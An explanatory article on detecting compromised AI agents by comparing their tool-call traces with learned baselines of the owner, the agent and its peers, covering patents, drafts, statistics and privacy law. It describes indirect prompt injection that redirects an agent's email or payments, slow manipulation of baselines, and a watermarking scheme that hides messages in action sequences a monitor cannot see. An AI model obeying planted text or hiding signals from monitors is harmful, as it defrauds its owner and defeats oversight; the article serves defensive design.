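# Checking an AI agent's behaviour against a learned baseline of the person it acts for

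## Why a valid login does not show that an agent is still acting for its owner

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks by calling tools such as mail, files or payments. Its principal is the person it acts for and whose permissions it uses. Mail servers and banks accept an agent's requests as long as its credentials are valid, and the credentials stay valid even when the agent starts doing something its principal does not want.

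Some identity and security companies have proposed to watch for agents that have stopped acting for their owners by learning a baseline, a statistical model of normal behaviour, and scoring how closely an agent's new activity matches it. If the score is low, the system would ask the owner for confirmation, cut the agent's permissions or stop it. The baseline may describe the owner, the agent's past work for the owner, or agents in that role generally. Most work so far consists of patents and proposals, and very few researchers have measured how well such a check works on agents.

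A purchasing manager might have an agent that reads her supplier mail, checks her calendar for delivery dates and prepares payments. One morning she types "pay whatever is due this week". The agent searches the inbox, opens four invoices, looks up each supplier's bank details and submits four payments. Each step is a tool call, which is a single request to an outside function, with its arguments. For a payment, the arguments would be the payee, account, amount and date.

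The model does not move money directly. *Tool-Dispatch Finality* (2026), an individual's unfinished draft at the IETF, the body that publishes internet standards, describes the steps in between. Text from the user or from a retrieved document enters the model, the model's reasoning produces a tool call, and the surrounding software (the runtime) dispatches the call, which then takes effect in the outside world. The manager's typed request and the text of a supplier's email therefore enter at the same point. The bank receives a payee, an account and an amount, with nothing to show which text led to them.

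The agent's execution trace is the time-stamped record of its calls, including their arguments, the resources the agent used and, where the software keeps them, the agent's plans.

### What credentials establish

Before the agent can do any of this, the company's identity system has to give it some proof of authority. The crudest way is to let it reuse the manager's login token, but then the bank sees only the manager. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a survey of about eighty standards, papers and industry reports, describes a better way, the "on-behalf-of" token. The agent presents its own credential together with the manager's token, and the authorisation server issues a new token that names the agent and the manager in separate fields, so the bank can see that the agent is making the request on the manager's authority. But according to figures in the survey, only 21.9% of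 organisations treat agents as identities in their own right, and 45.6% run them on shared keys.

Even the better token leaves a gap, which Otsuka and colleagues describe as authenticating the container and not the content. The bank can verify the token or the certificate, but not the model's weights, the standing instructions that define the agent's job, or the intent behind the next tool call. An agent with a valid credential can act outside its mandate a moment after the check because planted text has redirected it, the model has made an error, or a new version of the model behaves differently.

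Tighter limits on the token reduce the damage a misdirected agent can do. The company can, for example, restrict the token to payments below a certain sum and have it expire on Friday. But an agent that is allowed to pay invoices can still pay the wrong one, and a purchasing agent that could never pay a new supplier would be of little use to a purchasing manager.

A proposal of August 2026 called BIND ties the permission much more closely to the person. Benjamin, Jain and Nandakumar (2026), in *Binding Biometrics with AI Agent Identifiers for Delegation of Authority*, mix the user's face data into the token itself. For the purchasing manager it would go like this. The agent interprets her request and works out which privileges the task needs, which is its scope. Software on her side encrypts the agent's identifier and the scope and encodes the result as a string of bits, *A*, with enough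 redundancy that a decoder can repair a limited number of errors. A camera captures her face, and the software turns the image into a second string of the same length, *b′*. It then combines the two bit by bit with the exclusive-or operation:

*S* = *b′* ⊕ *A*

The agent carries *S*, together with her encrypted user ID and a hash for checking the result. When it wants to act, it hands these to an identity provider that stores her face string *b* from enrolment. The provider computes

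*b* ⊕ *S* = *A* ⊕ (*b* ⊕ *b′*).

Two images of the same face give strings that differ in relatively few places, so *b* ⊕ *b′* is mostly zeros and the result is *A* with some bits flipped. The decoder corrects the flipped bits, up to about 14% of them in the recommended setting, and recovers the agent's identifier and scope. A stranger's face produces too many errors, so the recovery fails. With 1,024-bit agent tokens, the best configuration recovered the token in 96% of genuine attempts on one standard set of frontal face photographs, and never for the wrong person. With 4,096-bit tokens, the recovery rate for genuine attempts fell to about 85%.

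A recovered token is good evidence that this person was present when this agent received this scope. Benjamin and colleagues set out to stop only attacks on the token: altering it, forging an identity, or reusing it for a different agent or user. These do not include an agent that holds a genuine token and pays the wrong account. They acknowledge that as authority passes along chains of tools and agents, it becomes harder to verify that individual actions still match what the authoriser originally intended. Their workflow also raises a concern, because the agent works out the scope that the manager then approves.

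The company could require a fresh face scan for every payment. That would catch some bad payments, but it would also use up much of the time the agent was supposed to save. The BIND proposal itself suggests keeping explicit delegation for critical tasks where agents pass work on to one another. However, a scan shows only that the manager was present, not whether she read the account number.

*SoulAuth* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source identity system that gives people and long-running agents each a permanent identity record. The record stays the same when keys change, sessions end or the underlying software moves to another machine, so an auditor can still attribute old events to the right agent. The paper explicitly states that identity continuity is not "Mind or Behavioral Continuity". Suppose the provider replaces the language model behind the purchasing agent on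 Monday night, and the new model reads invoices differently. SoulAuth would file Monday's and Tuesday's payments under one identity, which is right for an auditor who wants to know which agent paid, but it would not warn the manager that the agent's behaviour had changed.

The designers also distinguish whether an agent is the same one as before from whether its earlier authentication still deserves trust. After a software update, they leave the second question to the deployment's own trust rules, which could include a check against a behavioural baseline.

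### One payment, five explanations

Drift is a gradual change in an agent's recorded behaviour relative to a baseline, whether or not the change is harmful. Compromise means that someone other than the principal has gained influence over what the agent does. Either can happen without the other. An agent whose workload changes with the seasons drifts without being compromised, while a planted email can compromise an agent in a single call without causing any drift.

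The literature uses "drift" more loosely. In *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, a preprint from the security company Silverfort, Shavit (2026) counts drift as one of three attacks on identity, alongside a mid-session takeover and a hijack. Shavit simulates drift by drawing the agent's tasks more and more often from a different person's mix of work. This is a slow takeover that shows up as drift, and it leaves out the many ways an honest user's agent can drift.

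Suppose the purchasing agent's trace contains one odd entry, showing that on Thursday evening it paid an invoice into a bank account it had never used before. The manager's credentials were valid throughout. At least five different sequences of events could have led to that payment.

**Another person has taken over.** Someone used the manager's unlocked laptop, or stole her session, and told the agent to make the payment. The agent followed its instructions as usual, but they didn't come from the manager. This is compromise, and it is harmful unless she had arranged for a colleague to stand in for her.

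**Behaviour has shifted gradually.** Over several months, the agent began paying invoices earlier in the billing cycle, then outside office hours, then after checking them less thoroughly. Agents with a memory build up context from past tasks, so a correction the manager made in March can still affect what the agent does in June. The shift may be an improvement she asked for, an accumulating error, or the work of an intruder making small changes over time.

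**Planted text has hijacked the agent.** A supplier's email contained a line telling the agent that the bank details had changed, and the agent treated it as an instruction. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection, and it is both a compromise and harmful. Shavit gives an example from AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks for testing such attacks. The user asks who else is invited to a networking event, and requests their email addresses and a summary. The event's calendar description contains an instruction to email an address the attacker controls, and in the logged run the agent tried to do so. That run used a GPT-4o model from May 2024. In a small live trial with a current agent, none of the attacks succeeded. During a hijack, the manager is still the user, and every other call in the session may be exactly what she asked for.

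**The model or the software has changed.** The provider has moved the agent to a newer model, or an administrator has updated the connection to the bank, and the agent now takes account numbers from the invoice instead of the supplier register. This is a compromise only if an attacker made the change, but a routine upgrade can also make the agent worse at the job. Runtime attestation, which provides cryptographic evidence of which software and model weights are running, can expose an attacker's swap, but it does not show that an approved version handles invoices correctly. Even without a change, Otsuka and colleagues point out, the same model can take materially different actions when it receives the same prompt twice.

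**The manager's own needs have changed.** Her usual supplier went bankrupt on Wednesday. She found another one, and on Thursday evening, from a hotel, she told the agent to pay the deposit. The payment is legitimate and urgent, and an alarm would delay it just when she depends most on the agent.

All five histories can have the same payee, account and hour. They differ mostly in things the list of calls does not record: who was at the keyboard, what the email contained, which version was running and what had happened to the old supplier. If the traces are the same, a check that measures only distance from past behaviour must give all five the same score, however good its statistics are.

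### From audit records to agent traces

The idea of catching misuse through unusual behaviour long predates language models. In 1987, Denning's *An Intrusion-Detection Model* described a system that would search a computer's audit records for abnormal patterns of use. It would use measurements and statistical models to profile how each subject (such as a user) behaved towards each object (such as a file), with rules for learning those profiles and detecting departures from them. Denning hypothesised that security violations show up as abnormal use. Experiments on human impostors followed, and the proposals for agents rest on the same hypothesis.

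Fraud prevention adopted a related idea, behavioural biometrics, which identifies people by habits such as typing rhythm and mouse movement. In February 2020, Biometric Update's *Behavioral biometrics and persona-based security intelligence as a key fraud prevention layer* reported the company Deep Labs' argument for it. Data breaches had put people's personal details, and later their device information, on sale, so a fraudster could supply both. That left "the actions surrounding the actor" to analyse.

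Employers applied user behaviour analytics to their own staff. *Beyond Static Identity*, an account of the method by the consultancy Kroll, explains that users are still monitored after they pass a multifactor login, and that a sudden jump in the volume of data they open will trigger a response. The baselines can describe routine work. In *LEGION* (2026), a test for investigating agents that uses simulated employees, a compliance analyst receives 40 emails a day, give or take 10, and works through the company's remote-access network about 15% of the time. The analyst also has legitimate reasons to open many files in quick succession, which can look like data theft. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) describes behavioural detection as the only way to see an attack that uses valid credentials and legitimate tools, but adds that such detectors raise alerts far too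 often when used alone.

The use of behavioural baselines has only recently extended from employees to agents. An individual draft at the IETF defines a signed record for each action an agent takes and a baseline of normal behaviour to compare it with. The most developed proposals come from Daon, which sells identity verification. *Know Your Agent Starts With Knowing Your Human* (Steele, 2026) makes the company's case that asking whether the person logging in is who they claim to be made sense when humans initiated the actions.

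Daon (2026) lists three United States patents in a statement of 28 July 2026. The first, issued on 21 October 2025, concerns what the company calls the fidelity of the bond between a person and an agent. It uses a "Baseline Persona Model" built from the person's behaviour to detect unacceptable drift, and provides for returning the agent to an earlier trusted state. The second, *Methods and systems for maintaining behavioral integrity of autonomous artificial intelligence agents*, issued on 24 February 2026, covers the agent's own conduct and lists signals such as the pattern of tool calls, the time between them, the data they reach and the agent's plans. The third, issued on 21 July 2026, combines evidence about the person and the agent with the context of a request to decide whether a particular action may go ahead. If it may, the system issues what Daon calls a digital permission slip,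 which limits the action's type, scope and duration.

The patents give Daon legal claims over these methods. The company's statement includes no detection rates or false-alarm counts for any of them. Daon describes its current use of the technology as "ongoing R&D and product planning" for future features of TrustX, its identity platform.

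## Whose behaviour the baseline describes

A monitoring system might flag Thursday's payment as abnormal because the instruction's typing rhythm didn't match the manager's, because the agent had never made such a payment for her, or because purchasing agents in general don't make payments like it. Each comparison needs its own records, and a payment can be abnormal in one of these ways but not the others. If a colleague typed the instruction at her keyboard, for example, only the typing rhythm might differ.

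### Three baselines

A person baseline models what the person does directly, such as typing, moving the mouse and writing messages. A delegation baseline models the execution traces an agent has produced on the person's past requests. An agent baseline models what an agent in this role normally does, whoever instructs it. These names are not standard, and "behavioural baseline" can refer to any of the three baselines.

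To build a person baseline, the company needs sensors on the manager's devices. Daon's *Behavioral Biometrics 101* lists some of what a phone can record: how hard a user presses the screen, how long each touch lasts and where it lands, as well as the user's walk, posture and way of holding the phone. Software can collect this data while she works, but an agent running overnight on a server produces none of it.

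A delegation baseline requires the agent's traces and a reliable record of who made the request behind each one. The company can't build it until the agent has done a good deal of work for the manager. For an agent baseline, the company can pool the traces of all its purchasing agents without knowing who instructed them, so it can have a model ready on the day the manager first uses hers.

The table applies the three baselines to the five explanations of Thursday's payment. The entries follow from the data each baseline contains and are not measured detection rates.

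| What happened | Person baseline | Delegation baseline | Agent baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another person gave the instruction | Could reveal it if the intruder typed on a monitored device | Could reveal it if the request was unusual for her | Could reveal it only if the request was unusual for the job |
| The agent's behaviour shifted gradually | Cannot reveal it | Could reveal it against an old enough reference | Could reveal it if similar agents had not shifted too |
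| Planted text hijacked the agent | Cannot reveal it | Could reveal it if the resulting calls were unusual for her | Could reveal it if the resulting calls were unusual for the job |
| The model or software changed | Cannot reveal it | Could reveal it if the calls changed | Could reveal it if the calls changed and similar agents had not had the same update |
| The manager's needs changed | Cannot reveal it, but could confirm that she gave the instruction | Likely to flag a legitimate payment | Less likely to flag it, if other buyers also take on new suppliers |

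The person baseline covers only one kind of compromise, in which an intruder gives instructions in the manager's place, and it misses some of those cases. An intruder who steals her session and sends instructions from a program leaves no typing or mouse movement on her laptop. The system then has no score for the person, and its designers must decide whether missing data should count against the agent. With a planted email, the manager typed "pay whatever is due this week" herself, so her typing would match the baseline while the agent paid the attacker.

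On the other hand, the person baseline is the only one of the three that would help her when her supplier goes bankrupt. The delegation baseline would score the payment as strange because it went to a new payee at an unusual hour. But if she used her own laptop at the hotel, her typing would be evidence that she had ordered the payment herself. Steele gives another reason to check the person. Whoever gains control of the agent inherits all the authority its owner has delegated and can keep using it quietly, whereas a stolen card or password gives a thief only a session or a transaction.

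### How Daon models the person

Daon calls its baseline of the person the Baseline Persona Model. The company's February 2026 patent, *Methods and systems for maintaining behavioral integrity of autonomous artificial intelligence agents*, suggests three kinds of statistics for building it.

One is the Gaussian mixture model, which suits measurements that cluster around several typical values. Take the time for which the manager holds down a key. She might hold keys for about 90 milliseconds at her desk and about 140 on her tablet. A single bell curve would centre somewhere in between, on a value she rarely produces. A mixture adds up several bell curves *N*, each with its own mean *μ*, variance *σ*² and weight *w*:

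*p*(*x*) = *w*₁ *N*(*x*; *μ*₁, *σ*₁²) + *w*₂ *N*(*x*; *μ*₂, *σ*₂²) + …

The weights add up to 1. Training sets the means, variances and weights to the values that make her recorded timings most probable. *p*(*x*) is then high for a new timing *x* near 90 or 140 milliseconds, and very low for the timings of a stranger who holds each key for 250 milliseconds.

For mouse movements the patent suggests a hidden Markov model, which also takes account of order. The model treats a movement as a passage through states that the software can't observe directly, for example sweeping across the screen, homing in on a button and resting. A transition matrix holds the probability *a* of going from each state to each other state. Every state also has its own distribution *b* over the speeds and directions that the software does record. The probability of a recorded sequence *o*₁, …, *o*ₜ is then

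*P*(*o*₁, …, *o*ₜ) = Σ *π*(*s*₁) *b*(*o*₁|*s*₁) · *a*(*s*₂|*s*₁) *b*(*o*₂|*s*₂) · … · *a*(*s*ₜ|*s*ₜ₋₁) *b*(*o*ₜ|*s*ₜ)

where *π*(*s*₁) is the chance of starting in state *s*₁ and the sum runs over every possible sequence of states. Two people with the same average mouse speed can get quite different probabilities if one of them tends to overshoot buttons and come back.

Writing style calls for a different tool. BERT, an older language model, converts a piece of text into a long list of numbers called an embedding, and texts that resemble one another get similar lists. The Baseline Persona Model stores the average of the embeddings of the manager's messages, known as the centroid:

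*c* = (*e*₁ + *e*₂ + … + *e*ₙ) / *n*

For a new message with embedding *e*, the software can calculate the cosine similarity, *e*·*c* / (|*e*| |*c*|), which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. If the embedding responds to subject matter as well as style, the manager's first message about a bankrupt supplier could be far from the centroid even though she wrote it in her usual style.

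The patent mentions cosine similarity as one way to compare new behaviour with the model across all these kinds of data. That works directly for the writing centroid, but a mixture model and a Markov model give probabilities. An engineer would have to convert the results to a common scale, and the choice of conversion would affect how much each signal counts.

People's habits change, so the model needs retraining. Someone who breaks a wrist or buys a new keyboard will type differently the next day. Daon's method retrains the model continuously and can ask the person to approve new behavioural data before it enters the model. This can help the manager keep an intruder's typing out of her baseline, but only if she can judge the data, and nobody can recognise their own typing from a list of key timings. She could judge a description such as "Thursday, 9 p.m., from a hotel in Lyon" much better.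 Approval also needs a separate login check, since an intruder at her unlocked laptop could otherwise approve the data he had just produced.

The system also takes snapshots, which the patent defines as copies of all the model's parameters at one moment, taken while the model is uncorrupted. If the model later changes beyond the permitted limits, the system can restore the snapshot. To make tampering visible, the software computes a cryptographic hash of each snapshot, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the snapshot. Secure hardware signs the hash, and the system writes it to a ledger with a timestamp and version number. Different organisations, such as a compliance auditor and a security team, can each run a copy of the ledger.

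The ledger alone is not enough to restore the model, because nobody can recover a model's parameters from their hash. The patent therefore also allows each device to keep an encrypted copy of the latest snapshot in a protected part of its processor. If the ledger and that copy are both unavailable, the person has to authenticate again by hand. The signature also doesn't prove that the snapshot was clean. If the model had already learned from a week of an intruder's typing, the hash would still match the contaminated version. A cautious design would keep several old snapshots and compare them. Restoring a snapshot corrects only the model of the manager's habits and doesn't reverse any payment the agent has made in the meantime.

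### From the manager's habits to the agent's calls

Daon's February 2026 patent describes a system that scores the agent's signals against records of earlier agent activity, not against the manager's keystrokes. The patent states that these signals are independent of human biometric inputs. A score for the person can enter the final result as a separate, optional term.

According to the patent, agents often work for long periods during which the person supplies no new behavioural data. If the manager gives an instruction on Friday afternoon and the agent works on it all weekend, checking her typing gives no information about what the agent does on Sunday. Daon therefore wanted signals that would still be available when she was away from the keyboard.

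For the agent's plans, the patent proposes a baseline learned from previous sessions "for the same person and capability". A capability is a named group of actions, such as starting payments up to a certain amount to a specific vendor. The result is a delegation baseline limited to one capability, so the software would compare a payment plan with the manager's earlier payment plans but not with her calendar requests. For the pattern of tool calls, the patent suggests using at least one thousand authorised sessions with the agent, without dividing them by capability. Those sessions are all the manager's if the agent serves only her, but if a whole department shares it, the same procedure yields something closer to an agent baseline.

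A manager who used her agent five times every working day would need 200 working days, or more than nine months, to produce a thousand sessions. A thousand sessions of her weekly payment run alone would take about nineteen years. The more precisely a baseline describes what one person delegates, the less data there is to build it from, and the supplier list and the language model will probably both change before enough has been collected.

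The manager's way of working seems a poor basis for predicting her agent's behaviour, even if using it would save the company time. An agent that calls the bank's software directly doesn't use a mouse, and even one that works through a web browser moves the pointer differently from a person. Akamai, which runs security services for websites, trained a classifier to tell human browsing sessions from agents' and found that agents take sparse, direct paths: the pointer appears at one spot, moves to another and clicks. Mouse events are often two to three seconds apart, which Akamai attributes to the model's processing between actions. A Markov model of the manager's mouse movements would probably reject her agent because of these differences.

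Akamai's classifier also mistook some people for agents when they visited a page, clicked one link and left, because they had moved so little and so directly. A manager who delegates could be misclassified in the same way, since her own sessions become shorter and sparser as she hands over more work. Her instruction "pay whatever is due this week" takes 29 keystrokes and is her entire contribution to that morning's work. The Daon patent gives fifty keystroke timings as an example of what a snapshot might contain. Akamai's results concern the difference between people and agents in general, and do not show whether an agent picks up habits from its owner.

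The agent should resemble the manager more in what it works on than in how it works. If she deals with forty suppliers, her agent will mostly deal with the same forty. It will look in the folders where she keeps her contracts, and it will be busy at the end of the month when her invoices fall due. A record of the applications and files she uses might therefore predict some of the agent's calls. But people choose which tasks to delegate, so the agent's work is not a random sample of theirs. The manager might hand over every routine invoice and keep the difficult negotiations. Her activity and the agent's would then have little in common because the arrangement was working as she intended.

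An experiment could measure how much of a person's behaviour carries over to their agent. Researchers would record, say, fifty people doing a fixed set of office tasks by hand, then have each person instruct an agent to do similar tasks. They would build a model from each person's manual work and test how often an agent's trace matched its owner's model better than the other forty-nine. Guessing would succeed 2% of the time. Everyone would have to do the same tasks, because otherwise the matches would mostly reflect differences between people's jobs, such as paying invoices or editing code. Daon's July 2026 statement about its patents reports no such test, and Akamai did not design its study to answer this question.

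A more ambitious idea is to model the manager's decisions instead of her habits. A language model would predict what she would do next from everything she has written and chosen before, and the system would compare the agent's action with the prediction. Researchers have done related work on imitating individuals. Biometric Update's *AI model that copies human personality opens questions on deepfakes* reported in 2024 on an unreviewed preprint about simulation agents that copy a person's personality, and described their use as stand-ins for people in social science studies. Scientific American's *Can a Generative AI Agent Accurately Mimic My Personality?* reports that the question in its title is hotly debated, though it describes language models as expert imitators of how people write.

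Checking a payment would be harder than either of those tasks. A stand-in for a study participant can be useful if it answers general questions roughly as the person would. To check Thursday's payment, the model would have to predict that the manager would pay this supplier, this amount, into this account. Her usual supplier's bankruptcy on Wednesday was the decisive fact, and even a perfect imitation of her personality as of Tuesday would not include it.

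### Baselines from the agent and its peers

If a person's behaviour is an uncertain guide, it makes sense to build the baseline from the agent's behaviour instead. The field chief information security officer of Exabeam, a company that sells behavioural analytics, argues for this in TechRadar's *Enterprise AI needs a new model for behavioral intelligence*. Employees keep fairly regular hours, use a consistent set of applications and connect from familiar places. An agent may legitimately run at 3 a.m. and call dozens of services within seconds, and rules learned from employees would flag both. The article adds that an agent chooses how to complete a task, which puts another layer between the user's request and the resulting actions. The sensible test is therefore whether the behaviour is unusual for that specific agent.

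This opinion piece from a vendor offers no measurements, but its point about working hours is sound and needs no experiment to support it. The article also says that monitoring should consider whether the sequence of actions fits the agent's intended objective, since steps that are each legitimate can be harmful in combination. A baseline of past activity doesn't contain that objective, so the company would have to get it from somewhere else, such as the manager's request.

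*Agent Event Behaviour Analysis (AEBA)* (Sharif, 2026), the individual draft at the IETF, describes such a baseline in more detail. Sharif, an independent author, submitted it on 15 April 2026. It has no formal standing in the IETF's standards process and expires on 17 October 2026 unless he updates it. Sharif puts agents' rate of activity at ten to a thousand times that of human users, but cites no measurement. If both this estimate and Akamai's figures are right, agents can be slower than people between mouse clicks and far faster in their calls to other software.

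For each agent, the draft requires a short-term baseline, with a recommended window of 24 hours, and a long-term one of 90 days. Both contain at least the following:

- the number of events per minute
- the mix of event types, such as tool calls, payments and delegations to other agents
- the number of different tools used in a given time
- the computing cost of each task
- how concentrated the payments are on a few recipients
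- the hours and days on which the agent works, where it has a schedule
- the peer groups to which it belongs

These fields describe the volume and variety of an agent's work better than they describe any single action. The draft suggests measuring payment concentration with the Herfindahl index, which is the sum of the squared shares of all recipients. An agent that has made ten payments to each of ten suppliers has an index of 10 × 0.1², or 0.100. If it then makes one payment to a fraudster, the index barely changes, falling to about 0.098. An implementation could add a check for payees the agent has never paid before, which would catch this payment but would also flag the first payment to every honest new supplier.

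The attack in Sharif's worked example is much easier to detect than Thursday's. An online shop's agent normally makes payments of around $40, sends 95% of them through one payment service and handles about eight events a minute. An attacker's planted instruction makes it attempt $5,000 payments to a new recipient through a different service, with fifteen events in 30 seconds. The rate, the service, the recipient and the mix of events all change at once. These figures are invented to illustrate the method. Thursday's single, ordinary-looking payment would produce only a small part of that signal.

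The draft handles slow manipulation better. An intruder who changes an agent's behaviour a little each day can shift a short-term baseline until the behaviour he wants looks normal. Sharif proposes comparing the two windows and raising an alert when recent behaviour has moved far from the long-term reference. This helps against an intruder who works over a few weeks, but if the 90-day window also moves forward, an intruder who spreads the change over a year can shift that window too. A manager who changes suppliers over the summer would also set off the alert.

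Comparing the agent with a peer group offers some protection here, because an intruder who has gradually retrained one agent's baseline has not changed the others. Under the draft, a peer group is a named set of agents with a common purpose or role, and a recognised authority must sign the membership list. Without that signature, a compromised agent could claim to belong to a group with looser habits. For the purchasing manager, the group might be the agents of all the company's buyers. It would supply a reference from the first day, before any of her own nine months of sessions existed, and it would show that buyers sometimes pay new suppliers late in the evening.

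Pooling makes it harder to detect a colleague who takes over the manager's session, however, because buying what colleagues normally buy would fit the group baseline very well. The mandatory fields for each event in Sharif's draft identify the agent and the machine it runs on, but not the person who gave the instruction. This hardly matters when each agent has one owner, because the agent's history is also the history of her requests. With a shared agent, an observer using only those fields could not tell one person's ordinary behaviour from another's. The mandatory fields would need to identify the principal before the data could support a delegation baseline.

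Peer groups also tend to change together. If the provider moves all forty buyers' agents to a new language model on Monday night, they will all read invoices differently on Tuesday, so none will stand out. The draft therefore requires a signed record whenever the code or model changes. A shift that followed such a record would at least have a known cause, and a sudden shift without one would point to tampering. Sharif concedes that the method cannot detect a malicious agent that always stays within its baseline. For example, if a purchasing agent had favoured one supplier since its first day, its baseline would include that favouritism.

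Other designs also keep the person and the agent apart. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, define users and agents as two sets with no members in common and give each its own method of verification. A person might have to show that a living human is present, while an agent would have to match a fingerprint of its model and a "behavioural fingerprint" of its performance over time. A separate delegation record would tie the agent to the person responsible for it. The behavioural fingerprint is meant to expose a swapped model, so it addresses the possibility that a software change explains Thursday's payment. The argument is formal, and its theorems depend on stated assumptions about cryptography and the system.

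The identity company Incode divides the work similarly in a commercial product. According to Biometric Update's *Incode, Prove unveil identity layers to secure AI agent transactions*, the company uses the owner's biometrics to bind the agent to her and issues a token setting out what the agent may do. Its software monitors the agent's own behaviour for anomalies that might indicate a compromise. Incode, Ramil and colleagues, and Daon's February patent all use biometrics to establish who the owner is and the agent's records to judge what the agent is doing.

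### What the models store, and who agrees to it

These baselines require a company to keep a lot of information about the people its agents serve. Daon's patent lists the stored parameters of the Baseline Persona Model as transition matrices, embedding centroids and their thresholds. The person's wider data record can also include a name, historical behaviour, preferences and risk thresholds. A transition matrix for mouse movements does not reveal what the manager was clicking on, but the patent's examples of a snapshot include a set of fifty keystroke timings and a short voice embedding, which are much closer to samples of her behaviour than to abstract model settings. The system can keep these off the ledger by recording only their hashes.

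The patent gives the person exclusive rights over the models and credentials connected with her agent. That would be unusual in an office, where employers normally control the security data on their own systems. The patent's wording also doesn't settle what happens to her model when she leaves the company. She may want to take it with her or have it deleted, but her employer may need it to investigate a payment she authorised the month before.

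A delegation baseline may well reveal more about a person than their typing rhythms do. *Defending Human Agency in the Age of Agentic AI* (2026), an article by the law firm Loeb & Loeb, warns that the data an agent leaves behind as it acts now poses a greater risk than what it writes. This data includes locations, calls to other software, payments, timing, search queries, the steps of each task and the prompts, which the article argues combine to form unusually clear and durable records. A year of traces from a personal agent could include medical appointments, debts and job applications. A longer and more detailed history makes a better baseline, so the monitoring gives the company a reason to keep that history.

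Sharif's draft acknowledges the problem and requires implementations to minimise personal information in the event records, encrypt what they store and limit how long they keep it. Where possible, they should replace names with hashed or tokenised identifiers. A system can still check whether the agent has paid a supplier before without the supplier's name, which limits the loss of accuracy. The draft also says that the baselines themselves should be confidential, since they can reveal how users behave. Deletion is harder because each event record contains a hash of the one before, so that nobody can remove an entry unnoticed. Erasing one person's data to comply with the law may break part of that chain.

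The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) counts behavioural characteristics as biometric data when technical processing of them allows or confirms a person's unique identification, as it does when a model recognises the manager by her typing. Article 9 prohibits processing biometric data to identify someone uniquely unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. The delegation baseline is also personal data, because it records whom she paid and when, but a list of her agent's payments is much less clearly biometric data. A company that dropped the person baseline and kept the delegation baseline might therefore face lighter rules while holding more intimate information.

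DIRF, a set of digital identity controls from an industry body called the Cloud Security Alliance, also requires explicit consent before anyone trains a behavioural model of a person. Another control aims to prevent unauthorised digital twins, which are software copies of a person. The two controls are related because a model that recognises the manager's writing can also help someone imitate it. An attacker who obtained her style centroid could generate many versions of a fraudulent message and send the one that matched it best.

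Consent is harder to rely on at work. Under the GDPR it has to be freely given, and European data protection authorities doubt that employees can freely refuse their employer. A company that wants to monitor its buyers' typing will often need another legal basis and have to show that the monitoring is necessary and proportionate to the risk. The approval step in Daon's retraining does not solve this, because the manager only confirms that Thursday's typing was hers. She may have had no real choice about whether the company collected it. Her suppliers have had even less choice, although the agent's traces contain their emails, prices and bank details.

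## How an execution trace is turned into comparable numbers

One payment run might produce a trace of a dozen calls, and the next a trace of eight in a different order. To compare them, software has to reduce each trace to a fixed set of numbers. Daon's February 2026 patent, *Methods and systems for maintaining behavioral integrity of autonomous artificial intelligence agents*, derives its numbers from a graph of the tool calls, the time between calls, the resources the agent reached and the agent's plan. Shavit uses a moving window of 20 calls to measure how often the agent used each tool, how varied the arguments were and how the gaps between calls were distributed. Both designs later merge their measurements into a single score, but merging can't restore information lost in the measurements.

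### How often the agent uses each tool

The simplest measurement is a count. Suppose that over the past few months 50% of the purchasing agent's calls went to the mail server, 30% to the supplier register and 20% to the bank. In today's session the shares are 40%, 10% and 50%. One standard way to compare two such lists, *p* and *q*, is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The software averages the lists into a middle list *m*, here 45%, 20% and 35%, then works out how far each list is from the middle and takes the mean:

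JS(*p*, *q*) = ½ Σ *p*ᵢ log₂(*p*ᵢ/*m*ᵢ) + ½ Σ *q*ᵢ log₂(*q*ᵢ/*m*ᵢ)

The two sums come to 0.090 and 0.089, so the divergence is about 0.09 bits. Sessions with identical shares have a divergence of 0, and sessions with no tool in common have the maximum, 1 bit. *Beyond Entropy* (2026), a paper on reasoning in language models, writes this maximum as log 2.

Whether 0.09 bits is a lot depends on the number of calls and tools. Over 20 calls, the shares of an agent that follows the 50–30–20 pattern will differ from it by about 0.02 bits on average, purely by chance, so 0.09 would be noticeable. But if an agent normally uses twenty tools equally often, its shares over 20 calls will differ from the baseline by about 0.24 bits on average, even though its behaviour hasn't changed. The simulated offices in Shavit's tests offer between 11 and 28 tools, so this is a realistic problem. *A Distributional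 Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026), which applies these measures to language models' answers, suggests estimating the uncertainty by resampling the recorded data many times and seeing how much the result varies.

The same paper points out that the divergence measures the size of a change, not whether the change is desirable. In the example, the bank's share rose and the supplier register's fell. The divergence would be 0.09 whether this was an ordinary payment day for suppliers whose details the agent had already looked up, or the agent had stopped checking account numbers before paying.

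Shares also leave out the order of the calls. *AgentMark* (2026) uses this gap to mark an agent's actions so that its provider can later prove where they came from. At each step, secret bits help select the next action without changing any action's probability. In the paper's example, an agent booking a ticket still searches 40% of the time and books 25% of the time, but its sequence of choices carries a hidden message that a monitor could not detect by only counting actions.

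Comparing sequences directly fills part of this gap. *Agent Drift* (2026), which proposes an index of how stable agents' behaviour is, uses the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into another. If the usual sequence is "search, open, look up, pay", then "search, open, pay" is one deletion away. "Search, open, pay, look up" is two substitutions away, although its tool shares are unchanged. The measure is less helpful when the size of the job varies. A run with eight invoices is many insertions away from a run with four, even if the agent handled every invoice the same way.

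### The graph of tool calls

A tool-call graph records which calls lead to which. In the simplest version, each tool is a node, and an edge joins two tools when the agent has called one straight after the other. The edge can have a weight that counts how often this happened.

*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) uses a more detailed graph in which every call is its own node. Edges join consecutive calls and also calls that data appears to have passed between. This second type of edge could help explain Thursday's payment. Normally the agent gets an account number from the supplier register and passes it to the bank, so an edge joins those two calls. If the number came from a supplier's email, the edge would join the mail call and the payment instead.

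Zavrak's rule for finding these edges is rough. It skips responses of more than 1,000 characters. For shorter ones, it adds an edge if the arguments of a later call contain the response's first 50 characters, or any word of more than four characters from its first five words. An account number in the third sentence of an email would therefore usually produce no edge, even if a later call used it.

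Daon's patent suggests converting the graph into numbers with node2vec, which Grover and Leskovec (2016) developed for large networks. The method assigns each node a list of numbers, or vector, so that nodes with similar surroundings get similar vectors. It samples those surroundings by taking random walks through the graph.

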